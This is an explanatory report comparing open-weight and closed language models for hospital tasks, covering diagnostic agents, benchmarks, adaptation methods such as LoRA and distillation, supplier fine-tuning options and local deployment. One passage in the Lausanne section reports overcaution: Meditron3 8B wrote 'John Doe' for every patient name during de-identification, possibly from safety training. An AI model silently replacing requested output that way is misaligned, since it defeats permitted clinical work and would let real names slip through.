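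The researchers also did not report results for any closed model on their two other sets of cases, so the finding that open and closed models perform almost equally is based on the seven conditions alone. Qwen-3.5 was right in 83.8% of 2,400 cases of acute abdominal disease, compared with 70.5% for the best previously published open-weight result. It was right in 72.2% of 990 harder cases, taken from published case reports in ten groups of specialties, even though the scoring also accepted reasonable alternative diagnoses. Models probably differ least on common emergencies with a clear test result.

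### Letting the agent act alone

An agent that is right nine times out of ten is safe to leave unsupervised only if someone can tell which cases it gets wrong. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues tested a way to identify these cases. They ran each case five times with GLM-4.5-Air and measured how closely the five diagnoses agreed in meaning, counting different wordings of the same disease as agreement. If the agreement score was at least 0.90 out of 1, the agent could act alone. Otherwise, the case went to a doctor.

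Under this rule the agent kept 272 of the 551 cases (49.4%) and was right in all but three of them (98.9%). The other 279 cases went to doctors, who would have received 49 wrong diagnoses and 230 right ones. Agreement between runs was a much better guide than the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its diagnosis. When the researchers set a very high bar for that probability, the agent kept only 22.5% of cases and was right in 97.6% of them.

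The reason seems to be that a model can produce a wrong answer fluently. When the researchers removed the simulated patient's history, so that the patient made things up, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement between runs also fell sharply, as it should when accuracy drops. The model's internal probability fell much less, and for pneumonia it rose.

Under this rule the agent made three errors in 272 cases, a rate of 1.1%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could be around 3%. The cutoff of 0.90 is arbitrary and would have to be set again for each hospital and model. The agent made seven unsupervised mistakes with three runs instead of five, and one with ten, but five runs use about five times as much computing as one. On the harder cases from published reports, the best result was 89.9% accuracy in the 32% of cases that the agent kept, so it would still have been wrong in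 about one unsupervised case in ten.

The model makes some mistakes every time, so running it repeatedly doesn't remove them. In one case it diagnosed multiple myeloma when the patient had an overactive parathyroid gland, both of which can raise blood calcium. In another case, the label was wrong. The agent had correctly identified a rare inflammation next to the bowel from the radiology report, but the billing codes had no entry for it, and the hospital had recorded diverticulitis.

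The study was also a retrospective simulation, so no patient received care from the agent and no doctor had to decide whether to trust it. The simulated patient answered from a history that a clinician had already taken and tidied up, whereas real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes withhold important information. The agent also read radiology reports instead of images, and it was less accurate for older patients. A hospital would need a trial in its own emergency department before it let such a system handle half its cases. These limitations don't favour closed models, since the same rule works through an API for anyone willing to pay for five answers.

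### Small models in a Swiss hospital

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues ran their models on data-centre processors that many hospitals do not own. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) examined what a hospital can do with less powerful hardware. Researchers at the University Hospital of Lausanne had three older graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and rules barred them from sending patient data to outside services. They tested six open-weight models with between 8 and 24 billion parameters on seven zero-shot tasks, mostly using the hospital's own French records.

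The easiest task was lookup. The researchers inserted two invented sentences, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", some distance apart in half of 500 discharge letters, then asked the models what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with an *F1 score* of 99.81%.

F1 combines *precision*, the share of a model's answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct answers that the model finds. It is twice their product divided by their sum. Llama's precision of 100% and recall of 99.62% give an F1 of 99.81%. A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. A program that marked every word in a letter as a patient's name would have perfect recall, but its precision, and therefore its F1, would be close to zero.

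The models did far worse at finding the names, dates, addresses and other details that a hospital has to remove before it can share a record. The scores here are *macro-F1*, the average of the separate F1 scores for each type of detail, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. The four best models scored 0.33 or 0.34. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older kind of language model that labels words instead of writing text, scored 0.94 after training on about 3,000 of the hospital's own annotated documents. The paper's averages are hard to reproduce, but the gap is still very large with a plain average of the seven types it lists, which gives about 0.39 for the best models and 0.90 for RoBERTa.

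Five of the six models scored zero on names. One of them, Meditron3 8B, gave the name "John Doe" for every record. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught it to avoid repeating personal details. The wording of the instructions may also be partly responsible, since some of the models that failed on names scored up to 0.90 on dates and times. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on one of these five models to remove names would have released every patient's name.

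Other results were mixed:

- **Translation into English.** Clinicians were satisfied with the work of three general models. Mistral Small added no invented content in 20 letters, while Meditron3-Phi4, which its developers had trained further on medical text, did so in 11.
- **Side effects of cancer immunotherapy.** The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.35 at finding them in 400 discharge letters.
- **Letters for patients.** No model made the text easier to read than the original, according to a standard readability formula for French.
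- **Diagnosis and treatment.** Three clinicians rated suggestions for ten neurology cases, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion.

This study cannot show whether closed models would have done better, because the hospital could not send its data to one for testing. The comparison with RoBERTa, which also has open weights, shows that a model trained for one task can beat general models without such training. The newest of the six models dates from January 2025, and the study left out mixture-of-experts models and Google's MedGemma. It found that these six models, used without examples or adaptation, were not good enough for most of the hospital's tasks. Ten neurology cases are few, but they are enough to show that a tool often gives advice its users would not accept.

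### Where closed models did better

Two studies from 2026 compared recent open and closed models on narrower tasks, and in both a closed model performed best among the large language models. The first, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, used radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. The hospital's software highlights alarming words such as "fracture" and "metastasis", so it raises a false alarm when a report says "no fracture". Given ten worked examples, each model had to remove the phrases that denied a finding.

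On a test of 1,200 radiology reports, GPT-5.3 Chat scored an F1 of 0.974, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 0.957, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950. GPT-5.3 Chat's lead over each of the others was larger than chance would explain. Much of the gap between Gemma and GPT-5.3 Chat came from shorthand. Radiologists sometimes deny a finding by writing a note such as "(–) Metastasis" instead of a sentence, and Gemma missed about 31 of 169 such denials, while GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 5. When denials were written as ordinary sentences, Gemma found 97.4% of them and GPT-5.3 Chat found 98.8%.

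The comparison slightly favoured OpenAI's model because a radiologist had refined the instructions by testing them on GPT-5.3 Chat. The researchers later adjusted the wording for the other two models on about 80 reports. Qwen improved slightly and Gemma got slightly worse, so the instructions probably do not explain the whole gap. After training on 4,200 expert-labelled reports, small BERT-family models, the same kind as Lausanne's RoBERTa, did better than all three, with F1 scores of up to 0.985. For a hospital with one such task and someone to label the reports, the best choice was a small model trained for that task, rather than a closed model or a large open one.

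The second study, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers decisions about cancer treatment. Its 1,586 questions are based on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Each question describes a patient at one point in a guideline and asks for the next step, which is sometimes to request more information. For example, if a patient has metastatic bowel cancer and nobody has tested the tumour for certain mutations, the model should request the test before it recommends a drug whose use depends on the result. A fixed program scored the answers, and two oncologists who checked a sample mostly agreed with its scores.

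Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 37.2% of the questions correctly, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, answered 32.5% correctly. The difference of 4.7 percentage points, or about 75 questions, is unlikely to be due to chance (P = .005).

Claude led, but the other three closed models scored below most of the open-weight models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.302, below four of the five open-weight models, though its differences from those four were small enough to be due to chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.230 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.158, both below all five open-weight models, and 0.158 was the lowest score of the nine models.

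The ranking also changed with the kind of question. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a second set of 419 questions based on published reports of patients with bowel cancer, and counted the treatment chosen by the patient's doctors as the right answer. GLM-5.1 scored highest at 0.338, and Claude scored 0.280. This set is a weaker test of good practice than the guideline questions, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases and a model could give standard advice but miss the answer.

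All these scores are low. Even Claude was wrong, or only partly right, on more than 60% of the guideline questions. On 42% of the 2,005 questions in the two sets, no model gave the right answer. Strict scoring explains some of this, but a gap of 4.7 points matters less when neither model is good enough to use without an oncologist.

### What examination questions can show

Most published claims that open models have caught up in medicine rest on examination questions, which are easy to score because each has one right answer. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind on open models, gave 172 of them 326,100 questions, nearly all multiple-choice items from Chinese medical examinations. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 81.8% across the 93 question sets and scored 97% on questions from the American licensing examination, where people need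 roughly 60% to pass.

A test this large is good for comparing open models with one another. Models trained to reason step by step before answering scored 20 to 40 percentage points higher than general ones. One of them, Microsoft's Phi4-Reasoning, has only 14 billion parameters but did about as well as some very large models without such training. The fastest model was 2,000 times as fast as the slowest. A hospital in China could use these results to narrow 172 candidates to about five, but they would be less useful elsewhere because only 453 of the questions, or 0.1%, were in English.

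Bi and colleagues tested no closed models in OpenMedEval, so its results cannot show whether open models match closed ones. The cardiology study by Tarabanis and colleagues included both, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored highest, so open models can lead on knowledge questions. The scores may be inflated by test questions that appeared in the models' training data, especially licensing questions that have been public for years.

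A score of 97%, even if genuine, would be little evidence of how a model performs on most clinical work. An examination question contains all the facts needed to answer it, leaves out most irrelevant ones and lists the right answer among the options. The guideline questions on cancer treatment removed some of that help, and the best of nine leading models scored 37%. Lausanne's models had to read long, untidy letters and produce text that a clinician would sign. Bi and colleagues write that examination results show knowledge and reasoning, and that any use in patient care would need clinical trials, safety checks and regulatory approval. A hospital has good reason to reject a model with a low examination score, but a high score only justifies testing the model on the hospital's own records.

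### How the gap varies with task, size and date

The direct comparisons point in different directions:

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases (Buckley and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 405B, 70% | GPT-4, 64% | Open, 6 points |
| Diagnosis from records in one step (*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*) | GPT-OSS 120B, 68.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 76.8% | Closed, 8.5 points |
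| Diagnosis by an agent, seven conditions (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues) | Qwen-3.5, 90.0% | GPT-5.2, 90.7% | Closed, 0.7 points |
| Denied findings in radiology reports (*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*) | Gemma 4 31B, F1 0.957 | GPT-5.3 Chat, F1 0.974 | Closed, 1.7 points |
| Cancer guidelines (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | GLM-5.1, 32.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 37.2% | Closed, 4.7 points |
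| Bowel cancer case reports (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | GLM-5.1, 33.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 28.0% | Open, 5.8 points |

Closed models lead in four of the six rows, and one of the two open leads is over a model that was already old. The best closed model usually seems to have a small advantage, often smaller than the difference between one open model and another. How much this matters depends on the task. In the radiology study, a gap of 1.7 points would mean some extra false alarms. In choosing chemotherapy, a gap of 4.7 points could mean serious harm, although an oncologist would have to check either model's answer.

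Model size makes a clearer difference. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 551 emergency cases. In 77 of them (14%), the software had to stop the model because it had used all ten rounds without submitting a diagnosis. A model that small might run on a laptop, but it struggles to finish tasks with many steps. Size matters less on short, well-defined tasks, as Gemma's result on radiology reports shows. A hospital that reads that open models match closed ones should check whether the study used a model the hospital could run.

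The date of a comparison matters because both kinds of model keep improving. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the general gap in days. For each open model, he counted the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on a combined index of general ability to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

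The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Hospitals that are not allowed to use Chinese models therefore have to accept a lag of about six months instead of three.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, compared with three months in its earlier calculation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If that difference is real, public tests make open models look better than they are, and a hospital that tests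 models on its own private records may find a longer lag.

A lag of three to six months is short compared with how long hospitals keep a model. A hospital that validates a new model once a year will spend much of that year behind the newest closed model, whether the model it uses is open or closed. A closed model validated last winter may well be weaker than an open one released this autumn. But the general measures track the strongest open models, which are very large. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and its weights would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A hospital with a single 80-gigabyte processor has to choose from much smaller models, which are further behind.

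## How far can each kind of model be adapted to a hospital, and does adaptation help?

A hospital whose hardware limits it to a small open-weight model can try to bring its performance closer to that of larger models by adapting it to the hospital's own work. Hospitals adapt closed models too, but the supplier decides which methods they may use. Methods range from rewriting the model's instructions, which may take an afternoon, to training a new model, which few hospitals could afford.

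| Method | What the hospital needs | Possible with closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few worked examples | Yes |
| Retrieval | A current collection of documents and a search program | Yes |
| LoRA | Hundreds to a few thousand labelled examples and one graphics card | On some models, on the supplier's computers |
| Full fine-tuning | Labelled examples, usually more of them, and several data-centre processors for all but small models | Rarely |
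| Continued pretraining | A very large collection of clinical text and a cluster of processors | Rarely |
| Training from scratch | Billions of words, a cluster and specialist staff | Does not apply, since the result is a new model |

### Prompts and worked examples

A prompt is the text that goes to the model with each request. A *few-shot* prompt includes several worked examples, such as five old letters with their correct diagnosis codes. A *chain-of-thought* prompt asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Neither changes the weights, so both work with any model, and the hospital can reuse its examples when it switches models.

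*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks include finding diseases in notes, summarising records and assigning billing codes, using text from patient records, case reports and online consultations. Each model's overall score, from 0 to 100, is its average across all tasks. With five random examples in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models did better than with none, and 64 improved by more than a fifth. Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.2 to 51.4. Chain-of-thought prompts helped only 11 models, and those slightly.

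Part of the gain probably comes from showing the model the required format, because an automatic scorer can mark a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong format. This part of the gain is still useful to a hospital, since the software that files the answers also requires a fixed format.

An older study shows how much elaborate prompting could do for an open model. Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMedLM*, used Yi 34B, a general model without special medical training. With a plain prompt it answered 58.4% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test in the style of the American licensing examination. They then added four techniques, one at a time:

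- A fixed set of random examples raised the score to 61.5%.
- Adding worked reasoning to the examples raised it to 66.6%.
- Choosing the five most similar examples for each question raised it to 69.5%.
- Asking each question several times with the answer options shuffled, and taking the majority answer, raised it to 72.6%.

Meditron 70B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on medical text, had scored 70.2%. Yi also scored higher than Meditron on two of the three other tests, but lower on PubMedQA, which tests questions about research abstracts (77.3% versus 81.6%).

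Yi and Meditron have different base models, so this result doesn't prove that prompting beats fine-tuning, though people often cite it as proof. When Maharjan and colleagues used the same prompting on Llama 2 70B, Meditron's own base, it scored 67.2% on MedQA, three points below Meditron, and it also trailed Meditron on the other three tests. So the medical training did help. But prompting had already raised Llama 2's MedQA score from 46.4%, most of the way to Meditron's, without further training. The prompting method takes more computation when the model is in use, because a model that votes has to answer every question several times.

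Writing good prompts takes staff time, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, had small open-weight models write their own prompts for finding 19 kinds of information in dental notes. For each kind, a model wrote 20 prompts, revised them over up to five rounds and kept no more than three. A model's results with its own prompts predicted its final performance better than public general-purpose rankings did. A hospital could use the same method to choose between open models without sending any notes outside.

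### Adding guidelines and local protocols

Unlike prompting, retrieval-augmented generation can supply facts that the model never learned, such as which antibiotic a particular hospital prefers, provided that someone keeps the documents current. Tarabanis and colleagues measured its effect in cardiology by giving their fourteen models access to 123 guideline and textbook documents and comparing the results with the models' zero-shot scores on the same 449 questions. Human users of the question bank average about 78%.

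| Model | Type | Without documents | With documents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open-weight | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 |

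All fourteen models scored higher with retrieved documents, although five of the gains, including those of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, could have been due to chance. The weakest models gained most, whether open or closed. Llama 3.1 8B favoured answer "A" without the documents but not with them, so some of its gain had little to do with medical knowledge. Even with the documents, it scored about 31 points below DeepSeek-R1, so retrieval did not make it a substitute for a large model.

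Examination questions probably overstate the benefit of retrieval, because guidelines and textbooks contain many of the answers. Each model also wrote its own search query from the question, so part of the gain reflects how well it searches. However, a strong model has probably seen national guidelines in training, so even if it gains little from retrieving them, it might gain much more from a hospital's internal protocols, which are new to it.

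Recent partnerships between hospitals and closed suppliers rely on this kind of tailoring. Sheba Medical Center in Israel announced on 28 July 2026 that it would be OpenAI's first hospital partner outside the United States. According to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026), staff will get a platform that answers clinical questions from published studies and guidelines, with citations. Sheba will then add its own protocols and policy documents so that the answers reflect how it practises medicine. OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data, so the tailoring comes from the documents rather than from changes to the weights. PYMNTS reports that Cedars-Sinai and Mount Sinai, two large American hospital groups, are doing the same with OpenEvidence.

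This arrangement makes the hospital less dependent on one model, because the hospital keeps its protocols and can use them with another supplier's product. It would still have to rebuild the connections and repeat the tests. A specialised product may not answer medical questions better than a general model. In the cardiology study, OpenEvidence scored 81.3%, about the same as GPT-4o scored without being given any documents.

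### How LoRA works

Fine-tuning is useful when staff can recognise a right answer but cannot describe the rule fully in a prompt. The usual method is LoRA, which adds the product of two small trained matrices, B and A, to a fixed weight matrix W. The full formula includes a scaling factor:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The *rank*, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. The developer also chooses α, a constant that scales the correction. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix described earlier, a rank of 16 means that LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in W. At this rank, the model adds BA unchanged if α is 16 and doubled if α is 32.

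B normally starts as all zeros, so at first W′ equals W and the model behaves as before. Training then changes B and A in small steps until the model's answers resemble the hospital's examples. The product BA is as large as W, but each of its rows is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, which limits how it can change W. These limited changes are often enough to teach a model one narrow task, but they may be too restrictive if the model has to learn a lot of new material. A higher rank allows a wider range of changes.

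The trained matrices, together called an *adapter*, are small. At two bytes per number, the adapter for this one matrix takes up about 262 kilobytes, so a hospital can keep one base model with separate adapters for discharge letters and radiology reports. Alternatively, it can permanently add BA to W, and the model will run no slower than the original.

LoRA also needs much less memory for training. With common settings, full fine-tuning takes roughly 16 bytes per weight to store the weight and the running totals that guide its adjustment. A model with 12 billion weights therefore needs about 190 gigabytes. *QLoRA* saves more memory by storing each fixed weight in 4 bits, so the same model's weights take about 6 gigabytes, plus the memory for the adapter.

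In *Echocardiography Report Translation and Inference Based on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA Models*, Chiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA to train Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on a single mid-range graphics card. The models were trained to translate heart ultrasound reports from English into Traditional Chinese and summarise them for patients. A small hospital could afford such training. It is less clear whether it could rely on the translations, because Chiao and colleagues had no separate final test and found minor invented details in the output.

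### A small tuned model that matched GPT-4o

The strongest evidence for tuning a small open model comes from a radiology study published in September 2026, *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B, using QLoRA with a rank of 8, to read head scan reports and label any bleeding as acute, subacute, chronic, or acute on top of chronic.

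They trained Gemma by *distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce a stronger model's answers. After removing identifying details, they had GPT-4o label 2,000 real reports, 500 for each type of bleeding. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 artificial reports, each modelled on three real ones. They trained two versions of Gemma on each set of reports. One wrote "yes" or "no" for each type of bleeding, and the other had an extra layer that gave a probability for each type. All versions labelled the same 100 test reports, for which three radiologists had agreed on the correct answers.

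| Model | Macro-F1 | Reports with all labels right, of 100 | False alarms in 19 reports without bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.850 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemma, real reports, written answers | 0.845 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemma, real reports, extra layer | 0.792 | 75 | 4 |
| Gemma without tuning | 0.667 | 66 | 1 |
| Gemma, artificial reports, written answers | 0.645 | 58 | 2 |
| Gemma, artificial reports, extra layer | 0.635 | 54 | 8 |

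The best tuned version was right on 19 more reports than the untuned model and on one fewer than GPT-4o. It also learned GPT-4o's weakness at identifying chronic bleeding (F1 of 0.462 and 0.480), which both models confused with other dark areas such as old strokes. The test was small and came from one institution. Only 5 reports had subacute bleeding and 6 had chronic bleeding, yet those two types determine half of the macro-F1 score. A hospital would have to choose how many training reports to use without looking at the final test. When Mansuri and colleagues did this, they chose the version trained on 1,000 reports, which scored 0.812.

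Training on 2,000 artificial reports seems to have made the model slightly worse, though the drop in macro-F1 could be due to chance. GPT-4o may write reports that are too alike, without the unusual cases and phrasing found in real ones, but the test had too few rare cases to check this. Mansuri and colleagues write that models trained on artificial reports did not beat the untuned model at any training size, but in their own figures the version trained on 1,000 reports did, scoring 0.735 with a wide margin of error. Artificial reports would be easier for hospitals to share than real ones, so better ways of producing them are worth testing.

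Training the best version took 1 hour 39 minutes on a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Mansuri and colleagues estimated that training needed 15 to 20 gigabytes of memory at its peak, which would fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer card, but they did not measure the peak or try such a card.

They estimated that labelling a report costs $0.00016 on their own card, compared with $0.0024 with GPT-4o, or $0.0012 at OpenAI's discount for work that can wait. Preparing the tuned model cost about $6, mostly for GPT-4o's labels, so they calculated that it would pay for itself at about 900 reports a year. This assumes that the $8,000 card is busy for 4,000 hours a year and labels 4,500 reports an hour, a speed they took from published tests, which comes to 18 million reports a year. If a hospital bought the card only for this task and had 10,000 reports a year, it would spend about $2,700 a year on the card over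 three years, compared with $24 a year for GPT-4o. At that volume, the local model is cheaper only if many other tasks share the card.

A better reason to tune a local model for this task is that the tuned Gemma will still work after OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027.

The dental study needed even fewer notes, but annotating them took a lot of expert work. After the prompting stage, Chuang and colleagues used QLoRA to tune the more promising models on 200 notes that four dentists had annotated over four rounds. The tuned models found more of the right items but also marked too many wrong ones. The team then used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Most of the models became more selective and kept most of the gain. The best, Qwen2.5 14B, reached an F1 of 0.864 on 1,000 new notes, counting all items together.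 The study did not run the same test on any closed model because the notes could not leave the institution.

### Which closed models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is withdrawing from fine-tuning. A customer who tunes GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 just before the January 2027 deadline can use the result for little more than a week, because OpenAI shuts down tuned models together with their base models. Some customers may be able to keep a model running by paying for dedicated capacity.

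Microsoft gives customers of the same models more time. It promised in a blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), to run tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will run for a year after the base model's retirement, which Microsoft had scheduled for 14 October 2026. In May 2026 Microsoft also released *reinforcement fine-tuning* for GPT-5 to approved customers. This method rewards answers that a grading program scores highly, instead of training the model to copy examples.

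Google is adding fine-tuning services. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. In September the company had added a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning to its web console. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer uploads them to Google's storage, chooses the adapter size and starts the job. The finished model runs on Google's computers. Customers have still had trouble with model retirements. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer wrote that Google would shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro, the base of their tuned model, on 17 June 2026, while no Gemini 3 model was yet open to tuning.

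Most of the closed models that a hospital can fine-tune on Amazon Bedrock are Amazon's own. The July 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. A hospital that wants to adapt a recent Claude model on Bedrock has to use prompts and retrieval.

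A hospital that tunes a closed model from any supplier will have to repeat the training when the supplier retires the base model, if the replacement can be tuned at all. The hospital should keep its labelled examples and test set, since they will outlast any tuned model. Each new version also needs its own safety tests, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning can also leave traces of patients' records in the weights and bring new legal duties.

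### Training on medical text

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, and full fine-tuning as potentially producing higher quality. Google offers both for open models such as Llama 3.1, whereas its Gemini service trains an adapter. LoRA worked so well on the radiology reports that the extra expense of full fine-tuning is hard to justify for a narrow task.

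*Continued pretraining* also changes the weights but needs no labelled answers. The model keeps predicting the next token, as in its original training, but in medical papers or patient notes. Developers hope it will learn the vocabulary and facts of the field. The main danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the model loses general abilities as it learns the new material. AWS warns that this often happens when organisations train on their own data alone. It made this claim when it launched Nova Forge, a service for building custom models from its closed Nova family, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

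Me-LLaMA is a medical model made by continuing the pretraining of LLaMA 2 on a large collection of medical text and then training it on 210,000 instruction examples, according to Chiao and colleagues. Its developers reported that it beat other open medical models of similar size, and GPT-4 on more than half of their tests. In BRIDGE, however, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 32.3 without examples in the prompt, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1.

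That comparison mostly shows how quickly base models improve, because Me-LLaMA's base was a generation older. Other pairs in BRIDGE are closer matches, and medical training did little for them either:

| Medical model | Score | General model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 40.8 | Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5 72B | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 20.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 |

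MedGemma's lead could be due to chance, but UltraMedical's deficit of almost nine points is too large for that, so its medical training probably made it worse at these tasks. One likely reason is that training on a narrow set of instructions made some models worse at following others. Several medical models improved unusually much with worked examples, which supports this explanation. Meditron 70B rose from 15.7 to 32.1, and OpenBioLLM 8B from 14.2 to 33.1. With examples, MedGemma 27B reached 52.0, close to GPT-4o's 52.6, so its zero-shot score is not a good reason for a hospital to reject it.

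These results show that the word "medical" in a model's name is weak evidence of quality, so a hospital should compare a medical model with the newest general model of about the same size and give both the same worked examples. Medical training may still help with particular tasks. BRIDGE tests many different tasks, and a model trained for one or two of them could do well on those and still have a low average.

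### Training a model from scratch

A big health system can afford to train a small model from scratch for a limited set of tasks. AWS describes the data, computing and cost of training from scratch as prohibitive for most organisations, which is true of the large general models that cost millions of dollars to train. In 2023 researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York introduced a much smaller model, NYUTron, with about 110 million parameters, which they had trained on some four billion words of the hospital group's own notes. It makes predictions but does not write text. The researchers fine-tuned it for five kinds of prediction, including whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days and whether an insurer would refuse a claim, and it did better than older statistical methods on all five.

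In 2025 the NYU Langone group followed it with Lang1, a family of models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on hospital notes and general web text. After fine-tuning for similar predictions, the 1-billion-parameter version beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size.

Medical training may have worked better here than in BRIDGE because the training text was so close to the task. Notes from one hospital group contain local habits and patterns that help predict what happens to its patients, and general models were not trained on those notes. Few hospitals have an archive of that size. A smaller hospital can get some of the same benefit by fine-tuning an existing small model for a single task, as Lausanne did when it fine-tuned RoBERTa to find identifying details.

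### When tailoring repays the work

Worked examples are almost always worth trying first, because they take little effort and helped nearly every model in BRIDGE. Retrieval is worth maintaining when answers depend on local rules or recent guidelines. It is less useful for tasks such as labelling reports, where the text already contains the facts.

Fine-tuning makes sense for a narrow task that comes up thousands of times a year, changes little and has answers that experts can agree on. Labelling bleeding in scan reports is such a task, but giving general advice on treatment is not. The experts' time is likely to cost more than the computing. Mansuri and colleagues used 200 reports for checking and testing. If each took three minutes to read, one radiologist would need ten hours to read them all, and three radiologists read each test report. If the result held for other reports, a hospital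 with 10,000 a year would have about 1,900 fewer mislabelled reports using the tuned model instead of the untuned one.

But that calculation applies only to a hospital that would otherwise use the untuned Gemma. A hospital with a suitable contract for GPT-4o could have had the same accuracy without training a model. Tuning is therefore most valuable to hospitals that must keep patient text on their own machines, need a model that stays the same for years, or have a task on which even the best closed model does badly. Hospitals in the last group need experts to label the training data, because a model trained on GPT-4o's answers will reproduce its mistakes.

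The benefit may also be short-lived, because a new general model can outperform an older tuned one, as Llama 3.1 outperformed Me-LLaMA. Before a hospital pays to retrain a model, it should evaluate the newest untuned models it is allowed to use on its test set, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

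## Does running a model locally protect patient data?

Hospitals that accept a smaller model on their own machines usually do so for privacy. Bi and colleagues make the strongest claim, that closed cloud services "fundamentally conflict" with privacy law and that open models "eliminate these concerns entirely" because patient data never leaves the hospital. Chuang and colleagues also write that clinical notes cannot leave the institution, though later in the paper they accept that outside processing depends on contracts and institutional review. But American and European law both allow hospitals to send patient data to an outside service under the right contract. A local server can also leak data if nobody has isolated it properly.

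### One letter, two routes

If a doctor uses a model through OpenAI's API to rewrite a discharge letter in plain language for the patient, the hospital's software encrypts the letter and sends it over the internet. The model can only work on readable text, so the service must decrypt the letter when it arrives. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, another company, Cloudflare, handles this decryption for requests to OpenAI's American and European addresses.

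University Hospital Bonn in Germany runs open-weight models on a single server in its data centre, according to *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026). The deployment began as a pilot in radiology and is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees.

| | OpenAI's API, default settings | Bonn's local server |
|---|---|---|
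| Route | Over the internet to OpenAI and its contractors | Over the hospital's internal network |
| While the model runs | On the supplier's computers, where encrypted working data can remain for up to 24 hours | On the hospital's own processors |
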